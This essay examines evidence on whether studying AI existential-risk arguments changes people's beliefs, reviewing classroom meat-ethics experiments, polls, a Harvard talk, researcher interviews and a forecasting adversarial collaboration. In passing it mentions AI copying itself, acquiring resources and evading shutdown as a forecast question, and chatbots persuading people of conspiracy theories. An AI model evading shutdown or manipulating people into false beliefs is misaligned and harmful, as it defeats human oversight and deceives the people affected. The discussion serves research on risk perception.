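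A third of the meat group watched the whole video, but those students had also done the reading and sat through the class. Dividing the 14-point difference by 0.33, which gives 42 points, would therefore not isolate the video's effect. That calculation treats the study as if it had only offered students a video. Even among students who had watched no video, 38% of the meat group agreed, compared with 27% of the charity group.

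The video also gives an unusually clear example of apparent learning that was probably selection. In the meat group, 54% of the students who watched all of it agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 38% of those who watched none. Schwitzgebel and colleagues could not tell whether the video had changed minds or had mainly attracted students who already disapproved of meat. In a later study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer showed a film with factory-farm footage in about half of the classes, so students no longer chose whether to see it. Opinions did not differ between the classes that were shown the film and those that weren't. The students and the way of showing the film had changed between the studies, so this isn't proof, but most of the original 16-point gap probably existed before any of the students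 watched the video.

### Assigning people outright

The first meat experiment mainly illustrates assigned study, in which a question is examined by people who were not chosen for their interest in it or their view of it. It covered 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. They had enrolled in weekly discussion classes without knowing that some would later cover meat and others charity. One week, the meat classes read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels and discussed it for fifty minutes.

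The assignment was not perfectly random. In the spring, most of the classes were held in pairs at the same hour, and the university gradually raised the number of places in each from 5 to 25, so that students spread between them more or less by chance. The researchers couldn't arrange this in the autumn, and they describe that term's assignment as "more haphazard". A true lottery would have been better, but students who chose a class for its meeting time were not choosing it because of their views about animals.

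Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change because he had found that ethics professors behave much like other professors. The researchers call the project partly an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would change their minds. This gave both sides a reason to accept the design before seeing the results.

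All three expected opinions to shift, and they did. Behaviour was the harder test. The researchers obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students and looked at purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most small snacks. Before the class, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards the figure was 45% in the meat group and still 52% in the charity group. (A separate test with free restaurant vouchers found no difference, but only a third of the students used them.)

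Recording both groups' beliefs before the class is worthwhile even when assignment is random, because the groups can still differ by chance, particularly when a researcher assigns only a few whole classes. The 2023 study describes an experiment by Jalil and colleagues in ten economics classes, half of which learned about the effects of meat on health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58% of those students' purchases to about 54%, while the other students' figure stayed between 65% and 67%. Comparing the groups only after the lesson would have shown a difference of at least 11 points, but most of that difference existed before the lesson.

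Jalil and colleagues also found that meat purchases gradually returned to roughly their old level by the end of the academic year. A study of AI risk that surveyed people only in the last week of their reading might similarly record concern that would fade within months.

### When assigned people don't finish

Random assignment removes the choice of whether to start studying AI risk, but participants can still quit. Suppose a researcher assigns 100 people to study it, 60 of them finish, and 30 of those 60 are concerned. Concluding that studying AI risk leaves 50% of people concerned would assume that the 40 who quit would have reacted like the 60 who finished.

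Without further assumptions, we can only say that if all 100 people had finished, between 30% (if none of the 40 who didn't finish would have been concerned) and 70% (if all of them would have been) would have been concerned. If 35% of a comparison group were concerned, study could have had any effect from lowering concern by 5 percentage points to raising it by 35.

Knowing why people left helps narrow the range. If they left because they found the first argument weak and nothing later would have persuaded them, as in Trammell's model, the true figure is close to 30%. If they left because of a new job or baby, it is close to 50%. The figure could be even higher if a later chapter answers the objection that made people give up. A researcher can ask them why they left, though some will give their workload as a polite excuse.

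The width of the range always equals the share of people who left, so the surest way to narrow it is to have fewer people leave. Paying people only when they finish would help, as long as the payment doesn't depend on their conclusions. The researcher should also ask those who quit for their final opinions. The researcher can then compare everyone assigned to study with everyone not assigned, as in the offer design, which gives a weaker but valid answer. These opinions won't show what those who quit would have thought after reading the rest.

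The meat experiment also lost participants. The researchers excluded 174 students who missed the discussion, and others never completed the questionnaire, leaving usable answers from 1,032 of the original 1,332 (77%). If the losses were equal in both groups, the effect on opinion could have been anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 33, but the extremes are far-fetched because they require every missing student in one group to agree and every missing student in the other to disagree. It is more plausible that some students saw the reading on meat in their email and stayed away. If the missing students in the meat group had the same opinions as the charity group, the effect would shrink from 14 points to 11, which is still substantial for a single class.

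### Who takes part and what they read

Random assignment makes the two halves of a group of volunteers comparable, but the volunteers may still differ from the general population. Most people would not agree to spend months reading about AI catastrophe, even for good pay. Suppose 20% of people would volunteer for such a trial, and studying AI risk makes them 10 percentage points more likely to be concerned. If studying it would have no effect on the other 80%, the average effect across the whole population would be 2 points.

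The meat experiment largely avoided this problem because its participants had signed up for a philosophy course, not for the experiment. The lecturer told them that one week's reading was part of a teaching experiment, but nobody told them that the researchers would examine their lunch receipts. The university's ethics board approved the design in advance, and the researchers point out that the teaching was ordinary. Months of compulsory reading about human extinction would be much harder to defend as ordinary teaching, so a long study of AI risk would probably have to rely on volunteers.

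The choice of reading also affects the result. The students in the meat group read only an article against eating meat, although their teachers raised points on both sides in class. The teachers were all vegetarians who had asked to teach the topic. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% among one teacher's students to 59% among another's, so the person leading the discussion may have mattered at least as much as the article. In the follow-up study, the teachers had a mix of diets, and agreement still rose from 37% before the class to 54% after it. That suggests the result didn't depend on vegetarian teachers, but every student in the follow-up did the reading, so there was no control group.

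One-sided reading doesn't always persuade, however. The charity group read an article by Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries while people die of poverty. Afterwards, those students were slightly less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. The researchers suggest that the article may have provoked a backlash or simply made students realise how much they would have to give up.

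A study of AI risk could also randomise what participants read, to measure how the reading influences them. It could give half of them a list written by worried researchers and the other half a list written by sceptics. If the first list raised concern by 15 points and the second lowered it by 5, the effect of "studying AI risk" would depend on the list, and the study could not report a single effect. A list written jointly by worried and sceptical authors would be fairer.

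### What participants think the researcher wants

People who have spent three months on a reading list about AI catastrophe can probably guess the study's purpose, and some will give the answer they think the researcher wants. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, recommend keeping participants unaware of a study's purpose. In their three randomised experiments, even very large changes in what people intended to eat didn't lead to changes in what they ate.

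As precautions, Schwitzgebel and colleagues made the questionnaire anonymous, told students that their teachers wouldn't see the answers, and mixed the questions about meat with others about sex, luxury spending and illegal music downloads. The receipts were their best protection, because students buying lunch had no reason to think that anyone was studying their purchases. But stated opinions and purchases were only weakly correlated (−0.13), which makes it less certain that the opinions caused the change in students' behaviour.

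A researcher can't directly verify that someone believes in existential catastrophe, but could let participants divide a bonus between several charities, one of which works on AI risk, or check years later whether any of them had changed careers. Neither is a clean measure, since a person may think the risk is high but the charity is useless. A comparison group could spend the same three months studying another danger, such as pandemics, and then answer the same questions. Both groups would feel some pressure to seem worried about something, so a difference between them would be less likely to come from politeness.

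### Persuasion and truth

Even a study that overcame all these difficulties couldn't show that the lesson was true. A livestock farmer and an animal-rights campaigner can agree that one class moved opinion by 14 points and disagree about whether the change was for the better. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think eating less factory-farmed meat is morally better, but the experiment didn't test that opinion. It also couldn't show how much the students were responding to the argument, to their emotions or to the example of a likeable vegetarian.

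An extra experiment could show how strong a learning effect is as evidence. The researcher could give similar people equally long and polished cases for conclusions already known to be true or false, on subjects unfamiliar to them. If the cases for true conclusions convinced 30% of doubters and the cases for false ones convinced 10%, being convinced would have a likelihood ratio of 3. If the figures were 30% and 25%, the ratio would be only 1.2, and even a large learning effect would be weak evidence that the danger is real. The results might not apply to arguments about human extinction, because questions with known answers tend to be ones on which people eventually got feedback, and arguments about extinction may mislead people in different ways.

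## Experiments with a short exposure to the arguments

Most experiments on arguments about AI risk give people only a few minutes of material. Because the material is so short, researchers can assign it at random and get nearly everyone to finish it, which keeps self-selection and selective dropout small. But they learn only the effect of a headline, a paragraph or an evening's talk.

### Headlines and articles

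*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, three online studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another.

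Part of that rise may be general gloom about AI. People who saw the existential headlines also rated AI more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 and 0.12 points in the same two studies (the smaller figure could be chance). The question was also vague. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and Hoes and Gilardi recognised that this might mix up a catastrophe's likelihood with its severity. Headlines also contain hardly any argument, so people may simply have responded to the suggestion of danger.

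Full articles and videos seem to have a larger effect. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a study in which 500 American and Dutch participants each read or watched one news item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the study with 350 Americans and seven new items, and the average estimates rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

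Neither study had a control group, and participants could easily guess which answer a group that campaigns about existential risk wanted. The Observatory also reported how many people had become more "aware" of the risk, but counted anyone whose estimate fell as showing no effect. People often change their answers in both directions, so this method would exaggerate the influence of any article.

### One argument at a time

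*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the results of four informal polls that AI Impacts ran in 2024, with about 570 Americans in total and 500 in the main one. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and made the estimate again.

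When the argument came with a list of counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. AI Impacts left the counterarguments out of the main poll, where 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

If people were equally likely to move either way, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about 1% of the time, and one as uneven as 100 to 75 about 6% of the time. The rise in the main poll is therefore less certain than the fall in the smaller group. But AI Impacts compared different rounds of polling and didn't randomly assign who saw counterarguments. It also varied how people entered their estimates, which made a big difference. People using a slider moved more in both directions, probably because they couldn't find their old number.

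If the counterarguments did cause the fall, it isn't clear that they were good enough to justify it. One reader of the AI Impacts list thought they were consistently bad. Another suggested following each counterargument with a reply, but admitted that this might just reverse the result again. The effect of hearing the arguments may therefore depend on which side is presented last.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at getting people to raise their estimates, ahead of two real arguments, and third from the top for how compelling people found it. Some of the movement in the main poll must have been noise or a response to the introduction.

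We can learn little from the ranking of individual arguments, because only about 45 people saw each one. Suppose all eleven were equally persuasive, each with a 20% chance of raising a reader's estimate and a 15% chance of lowering it. In groups of 45, the percentage of readers whose estimates rose minus the percentage whose estimates fell would still typically range from −12 to +22 points.

### Telling people what experts think

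The argument from expert opinion did worst. It resembles the argument from close study, since both rest on the claim that the people best placed to judge the risk take it seriously. AI Impacts found the result interesting because people often cite experts in public to justify concern about extinction.

A likely explanation is that the experts in the argument were less worried than the participants. As AI Impacts states the argument, typical members of the relevant groups "frequently put substantial credence (e.g. 0.4% to 5%)" on extinction or similar disempowerment. Before reading anything, the participants gave a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%. Someone who starts at 11%, learns that experts say 5% and moves down is deferring to them. A commenter on the AI Impacts post proposed roughly this explanation, adding that people probably state higher numbers than they believe.

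The poll therefore doesn't show that the public ignores experts. A better test would randomly assign half the participants to see estimates from people who had studied the question for months, and the other half to see estimates from a less specialised group. This would still measure only whether people find the argument from close study persuasive, not whether it is sound.

Expert opinion also did badly in an informal vote among LessWrong readers. When one reader expressed surprise, another replied that AI experts had mostly dismissed the idea of AGI, and that five years earlier someone could have made a compelling case that nearly all of them agreed there was no serious risk.

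### AI experts and a five-minute reading

Field tried a similar experiment on people who work in AI. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages, which took less than five minutes. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on fears about AI systems with the wrong goals. Another was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and a third was an older warning by Bill Joy that was mostly about other technologies. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, was the control because it didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

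Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. Their ratings shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. Field suggests that experts hold stable worldviews and may become defensive when someone challenges them.

The experiment was too small to show that, since only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 per passage. Suppose the true effect of the three warnings, compared with the WIRED article, was a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, about what Hoes and Gilardi found with headlines. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a study of this size would detect that effect only about one time in four. Field's result makes a very large effect unlikely, but experts could still be as easy to move as the public.

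Dropout could also have biased the comparison if experts who disliked a warning were more likely to stop than those who disliked the WIRED article.

Participants found Russell's passage the most plausible. That fits poorly with the idea that expert authority always backfires, but the passage differed from the AI Impacts argument in giving reasons rather than a number.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including the possibility that language models understand human goals better because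 they learn from human data. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

The audience estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. That assumption probably raised the estimates. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and it is a better guide to the size of the change because a median can jump a whole range when a few people cross a boundary. Of the 89 people in the analysis, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer.

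About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, but Kestin and Soares could match only 89 people across both surveys and left the rest out of the main analysis. If none of the 40 people who answered only beforehand changed their minds, the share who moved up falls from 33% to 22%.

Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the shift, comparing a tendency to move up at exactly the rate they observed with an equal chance of moving in either direction. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the ratio would be the same whether people had responded to good arguments or wanted to please the speaker. The anonymous polling makes the second explanation less likely, but the speaker co-wrote the study, which weakens the evidence.

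The audience was also unusual. Before anyone spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Asking the same people before and after accounts for their high starting point, but people who give up an evening to hear why AI would kill everyone may also be unusually ready to believe it. The 6-point rise is therefore weak evidence of how the arguments would affect people who didn't attend.

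Outside news can hardly explain a change that took an hour. But without a control group, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of the mood in the room or of answering the same question twice. The organisers could have advertised more widely, allocated the seats by lottery, and that same evening polled the people who missed out. That would have shown how attending affected people who wanted a seat.

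### Why familiar people moved less

The people at Harvard who already knew the subject changed their estimates less.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

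(One other person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and people's starting estimates. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that familiar people had already heard the arguments and had less left to learn. If the arguments had raised their estimates in the past, they should have started out more worried than the newcomers.

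An earlier book or talk may have raised the estimates of people who already knew the subject, and the effect may have faded. Or they may also have known the standard objections, in which case the newcomers might have changed their estimates less if they had heard more of those objections. Kestin and Soares suggest something similar about the self-described experts, who may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments Kestin raised. The evidence is thin, since only two of the ten experts changed their estimates.

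Selection could also hide an effect of earlier study. People who know almost nothing about AI risk but still attend this talk may already be unusually worried, while people familiar with the subject may attend out of professional interest. The two groups could then start with similar estimates even if study had made the second group more worried.

The organisers asked about familiarity only after the event, which could also have produced some of the pattern even if real familiarity made no difference. Someone whose estimate had just jumped might conclude that they hadn't known much about the subject before, and someone who had heard nothing surprising might rate their own knowledge highly.

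### Interviews with AI researchers

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, came closer to reaching people who had not chosen the subject. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presented some arguments for worrying about advanced AI, and discussed their objections. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of the researchers came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to two major conferences.

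Gates's invitation offered money and asked about AI's benefits and risks, but did not mention AI safety. Usually fewer than 5% of those invited from the conferences replied. Gates thinks this favoured friendly, sociable people who had time, liked discussing their work or wanted the money. These traits probably have less to do with AI risk than choosing to attend Soares's talk does. But friendly people may be more likely to tell an interviewer that the conversation affected them.

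Shermohammed and Gates (2023) report in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* that the researchers were fairly evenly split on whether the arguments were valid. Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of them and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

In the interviews themselves, 24 of the 58 people with a recorded answer said they had changed their mind about something. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so. If none of the 39 people without a recorded answer had changed their minds, the share would be 25% instead of 41%.

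None of these figures shows the direction of the change, since a researcher who found the arguments weaker than expected could truthfully report a lasting effect. The transcripts provide slightly firmer evidence on whether people came to expect AGI, though someone can expect AGI without expecting it to be dangerous. Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, and nine of them also estimated when it might. Shermohammed and Gates checked four of these cases and found that the estimate came later in the conversation.

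People's own reports of change can also make a small effect look large. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned. In the main AI Impacts poll, which compared participants' estimates before and after exposure, only 20% raised theirs. The two studies used different materials, but they also asked different questions, and people can easily say yes when asked whether a warning has made them more concerned.

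In Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, the researchers' sympathy towards the arguments didn't predict whether they would report a lasting effect. This is some evidence against the idea that such conversations affect only people who already agree. Newcomers may have been more likely to report a lasting effect, as at Harvard, but Gates found it hard to tell.

Conversations can also persuade people of things that are false. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for it or against it. As the title indicates, the chatbot could argue people into these theories. (The researchers had it correct its false claims afterwards.)

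A control conversation would make interviews like Gates's more informative. *Just the Facts* (2026), another study of chatbots and conspiracy theories, has some participants discuss an irrelevant topic, such as cats versus dogs, to see whether their beliefs shift anyway. If Gates had discussed only AI's benefits with a random half of the researchers, we would know how many people report a lasting effect simply from talking pleasantly with an interviewer for an hour.

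### From minutes to months

The results of short experiments can't simply be scaled up to estimate the effect of months of study. Suppose one argument raises the average estimate by 1.3 points, as in the main AI Impacts poll. If each further argument had the same effect, ten would raise it by 13 points. If each had half the effect of the one before, ten would raise it by only 2.6. The second assumption may be more accurate, because AI Impacts says that its arguments often describe the same scenarios in different terms. The total effect could also be negative, since someone who studies for months will come across many counterarguments, and the small poll suggests that these can outweigh the original argument.

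In months of study, people can also do things they can't do in five minutes, such as check a claim, ask an expert about it, or work out why an objection fails. A weak response to one paragraph is therefore equally compatible with a strong learning effect from months of study and with heavy self-selection and no learning effect.

News can also change people's views over several months. Before showing participants anything, the Existential Risk Observatory asked them to name three events that could cause human extinction. The share who mentioned AI rose from about 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, probably because of news coverage after the release of ChatGPT. An hour-long experiment avoids this problem but can't show whether an effect lasts. Of the studies described here, only Gates's interviews included a follow-up months later.

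Short experiments could still measure who decides to continue, which is one part of the longer process. After the first reading, researchers could offer everyone a second and record who accepts. If the people who found the first argument weak mostly declined, the researchers would have observed the start of selective dropout, and they would already have the answers of those who left.

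## Sceptical forecasters who studied the question for weeks

In April and May 2023, eleven people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely spent eight weeks studying and debating the case for it. The median participant spent 80 hours on this, whereas most experiments on short arguments lasted minutes. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

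Nine of the eleven were superforecasters. They debated eleven people who were much more worried, and whose median estimate fell from 25% to 20%.

### The 2022 tournament

All eleven sceptics had already taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts, which gave anyone with a good argument a motive to share it.

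The AI experts and the superforecasters did not persuade each other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts were also more worried about other causes of extinction, but the gap was much wider for AI. The strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. They may have felt freer to make extreme long-run forecasts because nobody could check them soon, or their arguments may have been about the long run.

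*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes several readers who blamed the lack of persuasion on the tournament itself. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely seen the arguments before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. He also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI was hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them.

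### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed the 2023 project, an adversarial collaboration, partly to answer these complaints. It invited eleven sceptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. For the other side, it looked for people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended the first candidates, and the institute then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several of them also had strong forecasting records.

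Participants earned an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. The sceptics started with a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history. Everyone then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, and both had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also questioned outside experts, including one from the AI company DeepMind. The concerned group had less to read and worked a median of 31 hours.

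The forecasters used a narrower definition of existential catastrophe than the usual one. It covered only extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left a large and comfortable human population would not count.

| Estimate for 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
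| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, average | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, average | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who raised an estimate only to correct a typing error. The sceptics' average fell while their median rose, so the estimates show little sign of a general shift.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, though the sceptics' arguments may not have been the reason. Three of the six said they had changed because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One moved some probability from extinction to a takeover, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason. News of the response to GPT-4 would probably have reached most of these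 people without the project, and the project had no comparison group to show how much they would have lowered their estimates anyway.

We can express the sceptics' reaction as a likelihood ratio. A person who moves from 0.10% to 0.12% treats what they have learned as 1.2 times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. To move from 0.10% to 25%, they would have needed a ratio of about 333.

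### Whether each side could state the other's case

The sceptics might have kept their views because they never understood the arguments. To check this, the institute asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side, and Rosenberg and colleagues compared the answers.

The researchers found that each group's account of the other's arguments closely matched what the other group argued. The sceptics cited the speed of AI progress, instrumental convergence, the difficulty of aligning AI with human goals, and commercial pressure on developers to be careless. The concerned group said the sceptics would argue that extinction would require several unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that little evidence supports the case for AI risk. One sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence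 while writing as a member of the concerned group.

This is close to the fair test of engagement, which requires people to state an argument but not to agree with it. The sceptics seem to have passed, with one important omission. Their version of the concerned group's list left out its first claim, that human survival requires many things to go right. A reader pointed this out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary.

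A concerned participant called Teshi in the report explained why this claim matters. Sceptics tend to list the steps that lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, which gives a low chance of extinction. Concerned people do the same with the steps that lead to survival, which gives a low chance of survival. With five steps at 50% each, the chance of extinction is 3% by the sceptics' method and 97% by the other. Two people could agree that every step has a 50% chance and still reach opposite results, because they disagree about what happens by default.

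Rosenberg and colleagues themselves judged how closely the summaries matched. A stricter test would have removed the names and asked the concerned experts to pick out the summaries their own side had written. Rosenberg and colleagues also accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer than eight weeks.

Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned were satisfied with the sceptics and three were not. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood their arguments or got the facts wrong. Blake thought the concerned group spent too much time among like-minded people, working through disaster scenarios that would turn out like the fears of mass computer failure in 2000. But Blake admitted to "operating completely outside of my area of expertise" when forecasting the price of computing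 power.

That admission is a good reason to discount Blake's forecast of computing prices. It matters less for the estimate of extinction, because the disagreement about extinction mostly doesn't seem to come from technical facts of that kind.

### What they disagreed about

The sceptics expected AI to become highly capable. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, compared with 88% for the concerned group.

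The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected people to remain necessary for a long tail of important tasks and robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

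The two groups disagreed even more about what goals an AI would have. The sceptics thought many goals were possible, few of which would require killing everyone. The concerned group thought that most goals would give a sufficiently capable AI a reason to take resources that humans need. The median estimate of the probability that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the sceptics.

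The gap almost closed when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes at least one of these harms | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

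(Each figure is the median answer to a separate question, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

The sceptics therefore gave a 30% chance of serious harm and the concerned group 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) noted that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. These close figures don't mean that the groups nearly agreed about extinction, because the list of harms includes milder outcomes, some of them caused by people misusing AI. The sceptics were slightly more pessimistic about one of those, giving a 4% chance that misuse would cause a large fall in wellbeing by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

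Several sceptics objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Even a 0.12% chance of losing nearly all of eight billion people means about ten million expected deaths. A superforecaster who commented on the institute's summary thought a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction would justify spending far more on AI safety than the world does now.

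The sceptics studied the question at length and rejected the claim that catastrophe this century has a probability of 10% or more, but many of them agreed that the risk deserves much more attention than most dangers. Whether they are evidence against the claim that "AI risk is serious" therefore depends on which of these it means.

### What would change their minds

The two sides also searched together for events by 2030 that would bring their estimates closer. They and the institute came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the best ones.

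The most useful question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it occurred. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would lower their estimate of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it did not occur. Learning the answer would be expected to remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents.

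In another question that bears directly on the argument from close study, the institute named five AI alignment researchers and asked what participants would conclude if at least three of them halved their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe. The concerned group said they would become much less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they would not change their own estimates at all.

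If an alignment researcher's worry is evidence that the risk is high, then the same researcher's loss of worry must be evidence that it is lower. The seven sceptics said they would ignore such a loss of worry, so, perhaps without intending to, they were giving the researchers' opinions a likelihood ratio of 1, which means treating them as no evidence either way. One sceptic explained that these researchers "think very differently to me", and that the reason for a change of mind would matter more than the change itself.

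The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters had become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants would simply copy their peers. The participants more probably assumed that anything that could persuade people who reason as they do would persuade them too.

The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments. Gus, who called a 1% risk high, had discussed enough thought experiments at college to conclude that they deserve great suspicion. The superforecaster in the comments had a similar view of academic philosophy, where arguments from plausible premises often convince their author and hardly anyone else. Most elaborate predictions have been wrong, so this distrust is a sensible reason to start from a low estimate.

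But distrusting long theoretical arguments also makes the sceptics' verdict on this one less informative, because someone who rejects nearly all of them would probably have rejected a good one too. The concerned group has the opposite problem if its members are too easily convinced by such arguments. One commenter wondered whether they trust this kind of reasoning on other subjects or make an exception for AI. An exception would suggest that they were protecting an idea they were attached to. The collaboration didn't test this.

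### Two groups chosen because they disagreed

The eleven sceptics are good counterexamples to the claim that anyone who studies the arguments will accept them. They could restate most of the case. Selective dropout can't easily explain the result, because their hourly pay gave them a reason to continue after reaching an argument they rejected.

A believer could still say that 80 hours is too little, since many people in the concerned group had worked on AI for years. That reply is fair as long as believers don't raise the required number of hours whenever someone remains unconvinced.

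The collaboration is much weaker evidence of how most people would react. The sceptics had already heard some of the arguments in the tournament, and their forecasts were still below 1% when it ended. Anyone the arguments had persuaded by then was not eligible.

Suppose that good arguments would substantially raise the estimates of half of all superforecasters, and that bad ones would do so for a tenth. If a randomly chosen superforecaster is not persuaded, that is evidence against the arguments with a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If nine judged independently and none were persuaded, the combined ratio would be about 200. Now suppose that people who are still sceptical after a tournament are harder to persuade, so that good arguments would persuade 10% of them and bad ones 2%. If nine of these people were not persuaded, the combined ratio would be only about 2. The sceptics also read one another's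 comments, so their judgements were not independent and the real ratio would be lower still.

The superforecaster in the comments described the sceptics as smart people with no particular reason to be biased. Others objected that the institute had picked them for being sceptical. The superforecaster replied that the superforecasters in the tournament had not been picked for their views on AI, and they had hardly changed their minds either. If the less sceptical ones didn't change their minds after a little argument, and the more sceptical ones didn't after a lot, then the less sceptical ones probably wouldn't have after a lot either.

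This inference is reasonable, but it depends on how much participants argued in the tournament. One said that their group barely did. If that was typical, the tournament shows how a fairly ordinary group of superforecasters reacted to brief exposure, and the collaboration shows how a selected group reacted to long exposure. Neither shows how an ordinary group would react to long exposure, which assigned study would measure.

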